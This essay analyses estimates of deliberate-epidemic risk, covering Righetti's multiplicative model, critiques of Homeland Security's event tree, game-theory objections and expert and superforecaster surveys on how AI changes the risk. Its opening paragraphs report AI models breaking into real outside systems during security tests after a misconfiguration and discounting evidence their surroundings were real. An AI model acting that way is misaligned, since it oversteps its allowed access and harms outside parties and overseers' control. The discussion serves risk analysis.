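AI companies also had containment failures in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

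The companies did not intend to attack anyone. Anthropic's mistake resembles the CDC incidents, in which staff were wrong about what they were handling. The same misconfiguration would have mattered much less with a model too weak to break into anything, so an error rate that was tolerable for older models may be too high for newer ones.

An AI model can also make a human mistake worse. Anthropic judged that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Unlike an escaped virus, a model can sometimes detect that a test has gone wrong, and developers could train it to stop when it does. This would be a second safeguard, but it would depend on the model's judgement.

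The disclosures do not provide an accident rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tests the companies ran. Four incidents would be alarming in a hundred tests but would suggest that most tests stay contained if there were a million. The incidents may also not be independent, since one faulty setup can affect every test that uses it. Companies could make it possible to calculate a rate by reporting the number of tests alongside the failures, including cases where a model had a route out and did not use it.

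## Multiplying the steps into one probability

Righetti's model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success rate × operational success rate × rate of intent × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first three factors give the number of capable people in each group. Multiplying the counts in Righetti's main table by his rates of intent gives the number of capable attackers to expect in a year:

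| Group | Capable people | Attempts per million people a year | Capable attackers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 22,000 | 0.3 | 0.0066 |
| STEM graduates | 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.0030 |
| Others | 49,000 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Total | 171,000 | | 0.0101 |

The total is about a 1% chance each year that a lone wolf makes a virus and releases it.

Righetti puts the chance that a release causes an epidemic large enough to kill 10,000 people at about 20%. He bases this on three guesses: a 40% chance that at least one known virus design could start such an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounds up. He relied mainly on private conversations with specialists and gave his survey little weight here, because the respondents fell into two camps on whether a suitable design exists.

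With the 20%, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.2%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected toll is about 5,000 deaths a year.

### Why the published figures are lower

Righetti's own results are 0.15% a year and 2,000 deaths. These are medians from 100,000 simulations, each of which drew every factor at random from a range. The calculation above instead uses averages for some factors, and the average and median of a lopsided range can differ greatly.

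Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Each has a median of 10 and a mean of 37. Their product has a median of 100 but a mean of 1,369, because the one case in nine where both factors are 100 accounts for most of that mean.

The counts of capable people in the table are probably means. Using Righetti's central estimate for every factor instead gives 0.0077 attackers a year and a 0.15% chance of an epidemic, the same as his simulated median. The figure of 2.5 million deaths also looks like a mean. Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, and one with his 90% interval for deaths, 0.1 million to 10 million, has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500 deaths, fairly close to the published 2,000.

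For most decisions the mean is a better figure than the median. When the annual rate is uncertain, the probability of an epidemic next year is the average of the possible rates, and the high rates pull that average above the median. A lognormal distribution with Righetti's median of 0.15% and an interval as wide as his has a mean of about 0.35%, so someone who accepts his ranges should use a probability more than twice his median for next year. The same method gives a mean of about 8,000 deaths a year.

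### Which factors drive the spread

Righetti's 90% interval for expected deaths runs from 146 to 35,000 a year, a 240-fold range. For the PhDs alone, multiplying the tops of all six input ranges gives a result ten million times larger than multiplying the bottoms, but the inputs are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme at once. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, the squares of their log-scale widths sum to the square of the result's log-scale width, so the widest inputs account for most of the uncertainty.

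| Factor, for wet-lab PhDs | 90% interval | Top divided by bottom | Approximate share of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 40,000–400,000 | 10 | 10% |
| Laboratory success | 5%–50% | 10 | 10% |
| Operational success | 40%–100% | 2.5 | 2% |
| Intent, per million a year | 0.03–3 | 100 | 38% |
| Chance of an epidemic | 10%–40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 100 | 38% |

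Righetti attributes the wide intervals mainly to the PhDs' rate of intent and to the small chance of a very large epidemic. For STEM graduates, laboratory success matters more, accounting for about a fifth of the spread. Even so, a trial that measured their success rate perfectly would only narrow their range of expected deaths from about 2,900-fold to 1,200-fold. Laboratory trials are useful for judging what AI adds, but they can't make the overall estimate much more precise while the rate of intent is so poorly known.

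Changes in the factors also reinforce one another. Righetti found that raising only STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their rate of intent, to one per million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000 a year. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

### The result with help from AI

In the scenario where AI helps substantially with laboratory work and planning, the annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1.0%, with a 90% interval from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths rise to 14,000 a year, with an interval from 1,200 to 305,000. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because AI adds least to the group most likely to try.

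Today's interval reaches 1.4%, above the central estimate with AI. Uncertainty about intent and epidemic size widens both intervals, and anyone who thinks biologists are more willing to attack than Righetti assumes would raise both estimates. The ratio between the estimates is therefore less uncertain than either estimate, so the overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference.

A more severe scenario adds an AI system, or some other tool, that can identify viruses as dangerous as the one that caused COVID-19. Righetti raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the average death toll to 10 million. The annual risk rises only to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000, so most of the extra harm comes from deadlier epidemics rather than more frequent ones.

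### What the reviewers changed

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti asked them to give a range for each factor, showed them what their answers implied, and let them state a different final estimate if they distrusted the product.

| | Righetti, now | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, now | Reviewers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
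| 90% interval | 0.02%–1.4% | 0.15%–13% | 0.01%–1% | 0.1%–3.3% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. They also disagreed more than the similar medians suggest, since on several factors some of their 90% intervals did not overlap.

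The specialists expected AI to have a smaller effect than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number of capable people rose less than fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose elevenfold. One reviewer did not think AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker, and another thought the cost of equipment would still hold most people back.

Reviewers in both groups also doubted that a virus made by a novice would be as likely to cause an epidemic as one made by a biologist. Righetti uses a 20% chance for everyone. If the chance were 10% for people without PhDs, the central estimates would give 0.13% today instead of 0.15%, and 0.7% with AI instead of 1.1%. This change would account for most of the gap between his AI estimate and the reviewers'.

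### Is the risk large enough to act on?

Righetti compares his results with the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The definition covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. He concludes that both AI scenarios qualify. In the milder one, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. He values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, for a total of about $100 billion.

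The definition, as Righetti quotes it, specifies an amount of harm but no probability. Any epidemic in his model would meet it, with or without AI, since each one kills more than 10,000 people. An expected 12,000 extra deaths a year is different because it is an average, and in about 99 years out of 100 nobody would die.

The dollar figure also depends on choices that have little to do with biology. Righetti notes that lower values per death are defensible for the world as a whole, and at $3 million the extra deaths come to $36 billion. Using the means of the lognormal curves instead of medians raises the estimate to about 50,000 extra deaths a year, worth some $440 billion at his original value per death. A company could therefore place the same forecast well below or well above its threshold without changing its view of the danger.

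Righetti also plots his estimates on a chart of likelihood against impact, like the one in the British government's National Risk Register. The AI scenarios move lone-wolf epidemics into a more worrying category. This format avoids putting a price on lives, but an estimate with a seventyfold interval could belong in several likelihood bands. Righetti considers today's risk much lower than other public health priorities and favours targeted safeguards on AI systems, which he compares to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

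### When one step depends on another

Multiplying the steps is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. For the laboratory and operational stages, the correct product is

P(laboratory success) × P(operational success | laboratory success)

An analyst who uses the general population's operational success rate for the second term will usually underestimate the probability. Suppose a tenth of a group are able people who complete any step 80% of the time, while the rest complete it 10% of the time. The group's average is 17%, and squaring that gives a 2.9% chance of completing two steps. The true figure is 7.3%, because nearly half of those who pass the first step are able people, who are likely to pass the second as well. Over five steps the true figure is 3.3%, about 230 times the result of multiplying the averages.

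Several people who read an early draft of Righetti's report raised this problem. To allow for it, he increased novices' operational success rate from about 20%, but the new rate is 26% in his table and 50% in his text. The choice makes little difference to the current risk, which comes mostly from PhDs. In the AI scenario, his central estimates give an annual risk of 0.9% with the uncorrected 20%, 1.1% with 26% and 2.0% with 50%.

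AI could also weaken the link between the steps. Suppose it raises the less able people's chance at the first step from 10% to 60% but doesn't help them with the second. The share of the group that passes the first step rises from 17% to 62%. But more of those who pass are now less able, so their success rate at the second step falls from 43% to 19%. The share that completes both steps rises only from 7.3% to 11.8%.

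Righetti keeps the operational rate the same in his AI scenario because he assumes AI's help with planning roughly cancels out the lower average ability of the people who reach that stage. If AI helped only with laboratory work, his method would require a lower rate and produce a smaller increase in risk.

How much to correct is a matter of judgement. One reviewer objected that a person who is good at the science may be bad at keeping a plot secret, which would make the link weak. Another found the two stages too intertwined to estimate separately.

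Righetti also warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which long chains tend to produce a final probability that is too low. People forget to account for the earlier steps and hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. If ten steps each have a 98% chance of success, the whole chain has an 82% chance, but a cautious analyst who puts each step at 90% gets 35%. Righetti asked reviewers to estimate the final result directly as well, which gives them a chance to notice when the product looks wrong.

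### Homeland Security's event tree

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used a computer model with a much longer chain of steps to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. A committee of the National Research Council published a review of the model two years later. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains how the model worked and what the committee thought was wrong with it.

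The department borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor safety. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later one, so a single path through the tree is a complete scenario. This tree had 17 stages, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target, production of the agent, several chances for the authorities to intervene, and the response to an attack. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, given what had happened earlier on the path. The model multiplied the probabilities along each path by one another and by the expected deaths, then added up the results for each agent.

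The tree for one agent had 192,928 scenarios. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and would kill tens of thousands of people or more. Most of the experts who supplied the probabilities worked for one contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute.

The committee found a mathematical error in how the department treated repeated attacks. If terrorists who have succeeded once have a probability p of succeeding at each further attempt before someone stops them, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − p), or ten when p is 0.9. The department's formula gave 1.25. After the committee pointed this out, the department's analysts produced a new formula, which gave 91.

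Another fault was that the department divided every agent's risk by an undisclosed constant so that the risks added up to one. Readers could see which agents ranked highest but not how many deaths to expect. If better detectors and quarantine cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the published figures would change. The committee called the scaled results "essentially useless for further analyses", especially for deciding how to reduce the risk.

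Experts gave a range for each probability, and the model drew 500 random versions of the tree from those ranges. The committee showed that only the mean of each range affects the overall distribution of deaths, so the experts could have given single probabilities and the random draws were unnecessary. Means are preferable to medians in Righetti's model for the same reason. His ranges still show how unsure he is and which factors deserve more research.

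The committee's most serious objection was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more or less deadly than they had thought, the model's estimate of how often terrorists would choose it would not change. The National Academies wanted the analysis to calculate the probabilities of terrorists' choices rather than take them as inputs, and recommended models in which attackers observe American defences and pursue their own aims.

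The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2008) published *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* while the department was preparing a new version of the model. The Center accepted that the model was a significant computational advance, but complained that the department gave little weight to what was known about real adversaries' intentions and abilities. It also argued that ranking agents did not show how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other kinds of terrorism or with natural disease. Righetti's model does better here because it produces an absolute number of deaths and includes intent as a separate factor.

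### Attackers who watch and switch

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox makes similar criticisms of a simpler formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008). He argues that the formula ignores correlations between its terms and can misdirect spending on defence. An attacker's choice of target depends on how vulnerable the target is and how much damage an attack would do, so an analyst cannot estimate the threat separately and then multiply it by the other two terms.

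An invented example shows how much it can matter whether attackers switch routes. Terrorists use route A in 90% of attacks and succeed in half of those. They use route B in the other 10% and succeed in 40% of those, so 49% of all attacks succeed. The government then spends its whole budget on route A and cuts the success rate there to 5%. If the probability of choosing each route stays fixed, the overall success rate falls to 8.5%, an apparent reduction of more than four-fifths. If the terrorists notice and all switch to route B, it falls only to 40%.

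The government could have done better by anticipating the switch. If it had divided the same 45-point reduction so that both routes had a 22.5% success rate, the terrorists would have gained nothing by switching. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's proposal for two-level models of this kind, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off.

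Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that attackers can do research before committing to a plan. Suppose there are ten possible plans, each with a 10% chance of being workable. If terrorists can test the plans first, there is a 65% chance that at least one will work, and they will attack with that one. If none works, they may not attack at all. An analyst who multiplies the chance of an attack by the average plan's 10% assumes instead that terrorists choose a plan without knowing whether it will work. Probabilistic risk assessment was developed for nuclear safety, and it can fail here because terrorists, unlike reactor parts, can research their options before acting.

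This objection is most serious for rankings of targets or agents, since attackers can easily switch between them. It is less serious for an estimate of the total risk from deliberate epidemics. If better controls lead a would-be attacker to use a bomb instead of a virus, an epidemic has become less likely, and few of the alternatives could kill as many people.

Switching matters more when someone uses Righetti's model to judge one safeguard. If one company's AI system refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another company's or download an AI model that has no such safeguards. A calculation that credited the first company with stopping nine attackers in ten would then overstate the safeguard's benefit.

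The model also has no formula linking intent to the chance of success, though Righetti suggests that later work could add one. He assumes that the rate of attempts doubles. If it instead rose with the square root of the chance of success in the laboratory, it would more than triple for STEM graduates and more than quadruple for others, and the annual risk with AI would be about 1.9% instead of 1.1%. The square root is only an illustration, and nobody has data that would show whether it is the right choice.

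### Replies to the critics

Barry Ezell and four colleagues replied to the National Research Council in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), arguing that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism and that event trees remained useful alongside others. Intelligence agencies watch terrorist groups continuously, and analysts can use what they know a group has learned when they estimate the probability of an attack.

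Brown and Cox wrote that asking analysts to consider what terrorists know may be "worse than useless when the attacker knows things our analysts do not". The exchange became bad-tempered. Ezell complained that the critics had repackaged limitations his own article had already listed. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that he had not refuted any of their technical points.

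The intelligence argument is reasonable for an organised group that agencies have watched for years. It is weaker for lone attackers, who may have told nobody their plans. But the critics' preferred alternative is also hard to apply to lone attackers, because analysts need to know what an attacker wants before they can model him as rational.

Several other authors favoured game theory instead, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists their papers, including *The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory*. Another, by Gregory Parnell and two colleagues, sets out a bioterrorism model in which the government prepares, the terrorist chooses an attack after seeing the preparations, and the government responds. They demonstrated the model with invented data.

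A model like Parnell's can compare two ways of spending a defence budget. It assumes that somebody wants to attack, so it cannot estimate how many people do, and for lone attackers that number is the most uncertain part of the problem. The National Academies accepted that terrorists' actions are difficult to predict but said that its recommendation did not require such predictions. The aim was to measure the risk from hypothetical attackers who adapt well to American defences, which gives a deliberately cautious estimate.

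Another way to deal with the objection is to leave intent out and estimate what would happen if somebody tried. Righetti's central estimates give these chances that one attempt, meaning at least a month of serious work, leads to an epidemic:

| Who makes the attempt | Now | With substantial help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a wet-lab biology PhD | 1 in 38 | 1 in 19 |
| STEM graduate | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 175 |
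| Anyone else | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

These conditional estimates leave out the factor that researchers can measure least well. They are also the part of the model that laboratory trials can improve, and an intelligence agency with private evidence about intent could combine them with its own figures. However, they assume that defences stay the same. A government also can't use them alone to decide how much to spend, because a 1 in 175 chance of an epidemic calls for a very different response if there is one attempt a century than if there are ten a year.

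Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, two risk researchers, recommended in 2009 that analyses of terrorism should be "semi-quantitative", with numbers alongside a written account of the threat and how weak the evidence is. Righetti cites them and follows much of that advice. He sets out the arguments on each side before giving a number for most factors, and he has put an interactive version of the model online where readers can enter their own assumptions. A reader who rejects his rate of intent can replace it and keep the rest, which was impossible with Homeland Security's rescaled rankings. Aven and Renn also described expert judgement as the main way to reduce uncertainty about terrorism, because there is so little data.

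## What expert forecasts add

When too few catastrophes have happened to estimate a base rate, analysts can ask experts how likely one is. They write a question with a date and a threshold, such as "What is the chance that an epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" Each expert answers alone, and the analysts usually publish the median answer. In a Delphi study, the experts also see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own.

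The type of average matters a lot when the probabilities are small. Suppose five experts answer 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, the mean is 2.3%, and the geometric mean, which averages on a logarithmic scale, is 0.1%. One extreme answer can't move the median far, but this also means that the expert who said 10% has no more influence on it than if they had said 0.4%.

A forecaster can also consider causes that a model leaves out, but if the forecast is only a number, readers cannot tell which causes the forecaster considered.

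### The Lugar survey, twenty years on

In late 2004 and early 2005 Senator Lugar sent 132 specialists a questionnaire about weapons of mass destruction, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these estimates for attacks anywhere in the world:

| Attack | Median, next 5 years | Median, next 10 years | Mean, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
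| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorism | 10% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorism | 15% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological "dirty bomb" | 25% | 40% | 39.8% |

The biological question was about an attack with "numerous fatalities" but did not specify a number. Of the 79 people who gave a ten-year estimate, three answered less than 4% and four answered 97% or more.

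Righetti mentions a 50% chance of any such attack within five years, a figure the experts were not asked to estimate. Lugar wrote that their answers suggested a combined risk "as high as 50%" over five years and 70% over ten, but did not explain the calculation. The figures may come from combining the four medians as if the attacks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%. Lugar warned in the same passage that the risks are not independent, so this method is invalid.

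Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) report in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that none of these attacks has happened since. That does not prove the median expert wrong, because a 20% chance of an attack leaves an 80% chance of no attack. The five-year estimates of 10% to 25% could be valid even if no attack occurred, although Arms Control Wonk (2009) remarked as the first deadline approached that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for them to be valid.

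The four types of attack are better evidence together than separately. If they were independent, the experts' ten-year medians would imply a 33% chance of seeing none of them, while estimates of 1% for each would imply a 96% chance. None occurred, which favours the 1% estimates by about three to one. This suggests that the experts' estimates were too high, but it is far from proof.

Booker and colleagues are harsher, calling the experts poor predictors partly because so few answered zero. This is an unfair test, since an answer of 1% would have been almost as accurate. Their other criticisms are stronger. Across the eight questions about attacks, 12% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring band. Some people may have written 50% to mean they did not know. They also estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8%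 of the variation in the answers, and most of the rest presumably depended on who was answering.

Lugar chose respondents whose opinions he valued, so they were not a neutral sample. He had co-founded an American programme to secure Soviet weapons, and the respondents included Sam Nunn, its other founder. None of the 84 people who answered a question about spending thought their country spent too much on preventing proliferation.

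Lugar said that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll", but most people who cited it left that out. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that referred to the survey. Of these, 105 used or repeated it without rejecting its methods, though 15 of the 105 raised some doubts. An appendix from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes one author who presented the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of an attack on the United States.

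Another forecast from the period is even harder to score. Kellerhals (2008), in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*, quotes a commission set up by the US Congress as saying it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013 unless the world acted decisively. The commission set no minimum number of deaths, so a small chemical attack might count, and if no attack came, its members could say the world had acted decisively.

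### Specialists and superforecasters

During the American review of gain-of-function research, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) argued in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that nobody could assess the security risks of such research without first estimating how likely bioweapons were to threaten the country and how likely legitimate research was to be misused. They ran a modified Delphi study of American experts and found large differences of opinion, which Boddie (2015), in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, described to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. If the experts disagree widely, the advice a government gets will depend heavily on which of them it consults.

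The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, compared specialists with superforecasters. Its 169 participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The institute kept the questions about the worst pandemics out of these discussions to avoid creating information hazards, and asked them in private surveys before and after. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

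| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The experts' median probability of an engineered pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity was less than four times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times higher. Dividing each group's second median by its first suggests that the experts thought about one such pandemic in three would end in extinction, compared with one in 80 for the superforecasters. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates also depended on a guess about how likely such a pandemic is to end in extinction, for which there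 is no data.

The expert figures come from very few people. The institute classed 14 participants as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. It had recruited some experts for their interest in existential risk, so they may have been more worried than most of their field.

The superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk did not converge during discussion. By the end, the superforecasters had cut their estimate for engineered pathogens about tenfold, while the experts' estimate had risen slightly. Half of the experts dropped out, which could account for some of the change in their estimate.

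Many of the arguments were about base rates. For a natural pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity, the teams most often cited a historical rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The median forecasts were lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for experts, mostly because they expected modern medicine to prevent so many deaths. For bioweapons, participants disagreed about whether to count failed attempts, or plotters who would have used such a weapon if they had one. Most counted only successful attacks, which left them with a base rate of zero for most of the questions.

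The experts' answers were also hard to reconcile with one another. They gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity by 2100, yet their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero. The first estimate might reflect accidents or events after 2050. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with the ways a catastrophe could happen. Those who thought an attack had a 10% chance may also have given the most likely number of attacks, zero, instead of the average, 0.1.

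The superforecasters expected 0.038 attacks of that size by terrorists or other non-state actors by 2050, or about 0.14% a year. This is close to Righetti's 0.15%, although he defines the event differently. The superforecasters expected 0.15 such attacks by states over the same period, about four times as many. Most published models of biological risk leave states out.

### What AI would change

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. Participants also estimated how that risk would change in 13 scenarios in which AI reached a specified capability by early 2026. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers, so the two groups disagreed much less here than in the tournament.

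Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of their answers. The condition for the 1.5% estimate was therefore already true when the Forecasting Research Institute published the study that July. The institute thought AI had probably also reached a second capability from the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

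The risk had not necessarily jumped to 1.5%. Participants who expected this capability in the 2030s had to imagine it arriving years early, and they may have assumed that AI would be far more advanced in other ways too. Success on the test turned out to be a weaker sign of danger than they had forecast. When the institute put a similar question to another panel later in 2025, after o3 had passed the test, the median was still 0.3%.

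The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if three safeguards were in place: the most advanced models were proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections; AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions; and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. But developers already publish the weights of many capable models, so the 0.4% estimate assumes a large change in how the industry works.

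### The forecasts of the Active Site trial

Active Site's trial of novices in a laboratory made it possible to check forecasters against a result. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many participants would complete the three central tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers:

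| | Internet only | Internet and AI | AI group's rate divided by the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, although the virologists knew the work best. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small, and the institute found no statistically significant difference between them in any of its tests, though their order stayed the same in more than 75% of resampled versions of the data.

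The virologists predicted better than the superforecasters how many times more likely AI makes success, which is the number that matters most for a risk chain. Their medians imply a factor of 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a factor of 2. Active Site's researchers estimated 1.32 when they pooled all the tasks. The virologists' main error was to expect nearly a third of novices to succeed without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner with no teacher.

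Taken with the 2025 study, these results show that forecasters erred in opposite directions. They underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in the lab. A panel that makes both errors could still arrive at a sensible estimate of overall risk, but only if the errors happened to cancel out.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately, the median was 0.18% and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, so they still disagreed widely about the outbreak. Much of the uncertainty is about motives and how a released virus would behave, and the trial tested neither.

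Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable, since the trial used models from mid-2025 and the question was about 2028.

The answers also moved much closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but the participants had seen other people's figures, as had the reviewers of Righetti's model, so some may simply have moved towards the group. The two panels had the same median, 0.3%, but this is weaker support than it appears because the institute had published the first panel's figure before it questioned the second.

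The panel's answers about hypothetical results may be the most useful. The institute asked the panel to estimate outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial found that 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it. The panel's median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. So a fivefold increase in novices' success slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, and a tenfold increase roughly quadrupled it.

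Both answers fit a simple model in which novices account for about a third of today's risk and AI changes only the risk from novices. If that third grows fivefold, the total becomes 2/3 + 5/3, or 2.3 times its present level. If it grows tenfold, the total is four times as large. In Righetti's model, people without biology PhDs account for about a quarter of today's capable attackers. The two shares roughly agree, although the panel's question also covered accidents and states. This suggests that forecasters were thinking about the problem in a similar way even where their totals differed.

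### Forecasts from 2026

Newer surveys mostly cover AI or global catastrophes in general, and their results depend heavily on the question and the panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, above 10%. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%.

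The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports far less pessimistic forecasts. In its survey from May and June 2026, both experts and superforecasters gave at most a one-in-four chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. The threshold for deaths is much lower than the Delphi study's, and the threshold for damage is the same. Much of the gap may be because the Delphi study's list includes slow harms such as inequality and unemployment, which could cost $100 billion without any single event. The list also combines weapons with cyberattacks, so the study's results cannot be compared directly with the 0.3% for epidemics.

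AI models now make such forecasts too. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. In September the institute began publishing the median forecast of four leading models on catastrophic risks, including human-caused epidemics. The models gave an 8.5% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, about twice the 4.2% that the institute's human experts gave. On catastrophes caused by AI, the four models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

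These forecasts are easy to repeat, so the institute can update them every week and ask about many dates and death tolls, which makes it easier to catch the kind of inconsistency that appeared in the tournament. But the four AI models do not count as four independent experts, because they learned from much of the same text. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) also explains that each model searches the web before answering, where it can find what human panels have already said.

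### Checking forecasts against events

When events are rare, telling good forecasters from bad ones takes as long as telling two possible rates apart. Suppose one forecaster always gives a probability of 0.3% and another always gives 0.03%, and the first is right. With one question a year about human-caused epidemics, it would take about seven centuries, on average, for the results to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Until an epidemic happens, any scoring rule will rank the forecaster with the lowest probability first.

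Forecasters can build a record more quickly on smaller events. *Top Forecasters On The Plague* (Alexander, 2026) reports a forecast that the group Sentinel made in October 2026, after a technician at a Siberian laboratory died, reportedly of plague. Sentinel gave a 0.7% chance, with a range of 0.1% to 2.0%, of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months. It explained that it knew of no further cases, that the authorities had isolated contacts quickly and that antibiotics usually contain plague. Anyone can check the outcome in a year, and a few hundred similar forecasts would begin to show whether events the group rates at 0.7% happen about 0.7% of the time.

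The Biosecurity Forecasting Group's *Join our next forecasting round* announced a tournament for the summer of 2026, with 25 questions on outbreaks of measles, cholera, avian influenza and other diseases, and an AI model competing against people. The tournament comes closer to meeting JASON's demand that forecasters of rare attacks also predict events that happen often enough to check. But measles and cholera spread without anyone intending it, so a good score would show skill at judging how outbreaks grow and how governments respond, not at judging how many people will try to start an outbreak.

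## The same method applied to nuclear terrorism and cyberattacks

Analysts of nuclear terrorism have to multiply estimated probabilities, much as Righetti does for epidemics, because no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb. Criminals attack computer systems every day, so analysts of cyberattacks can check many of their estimates against events.

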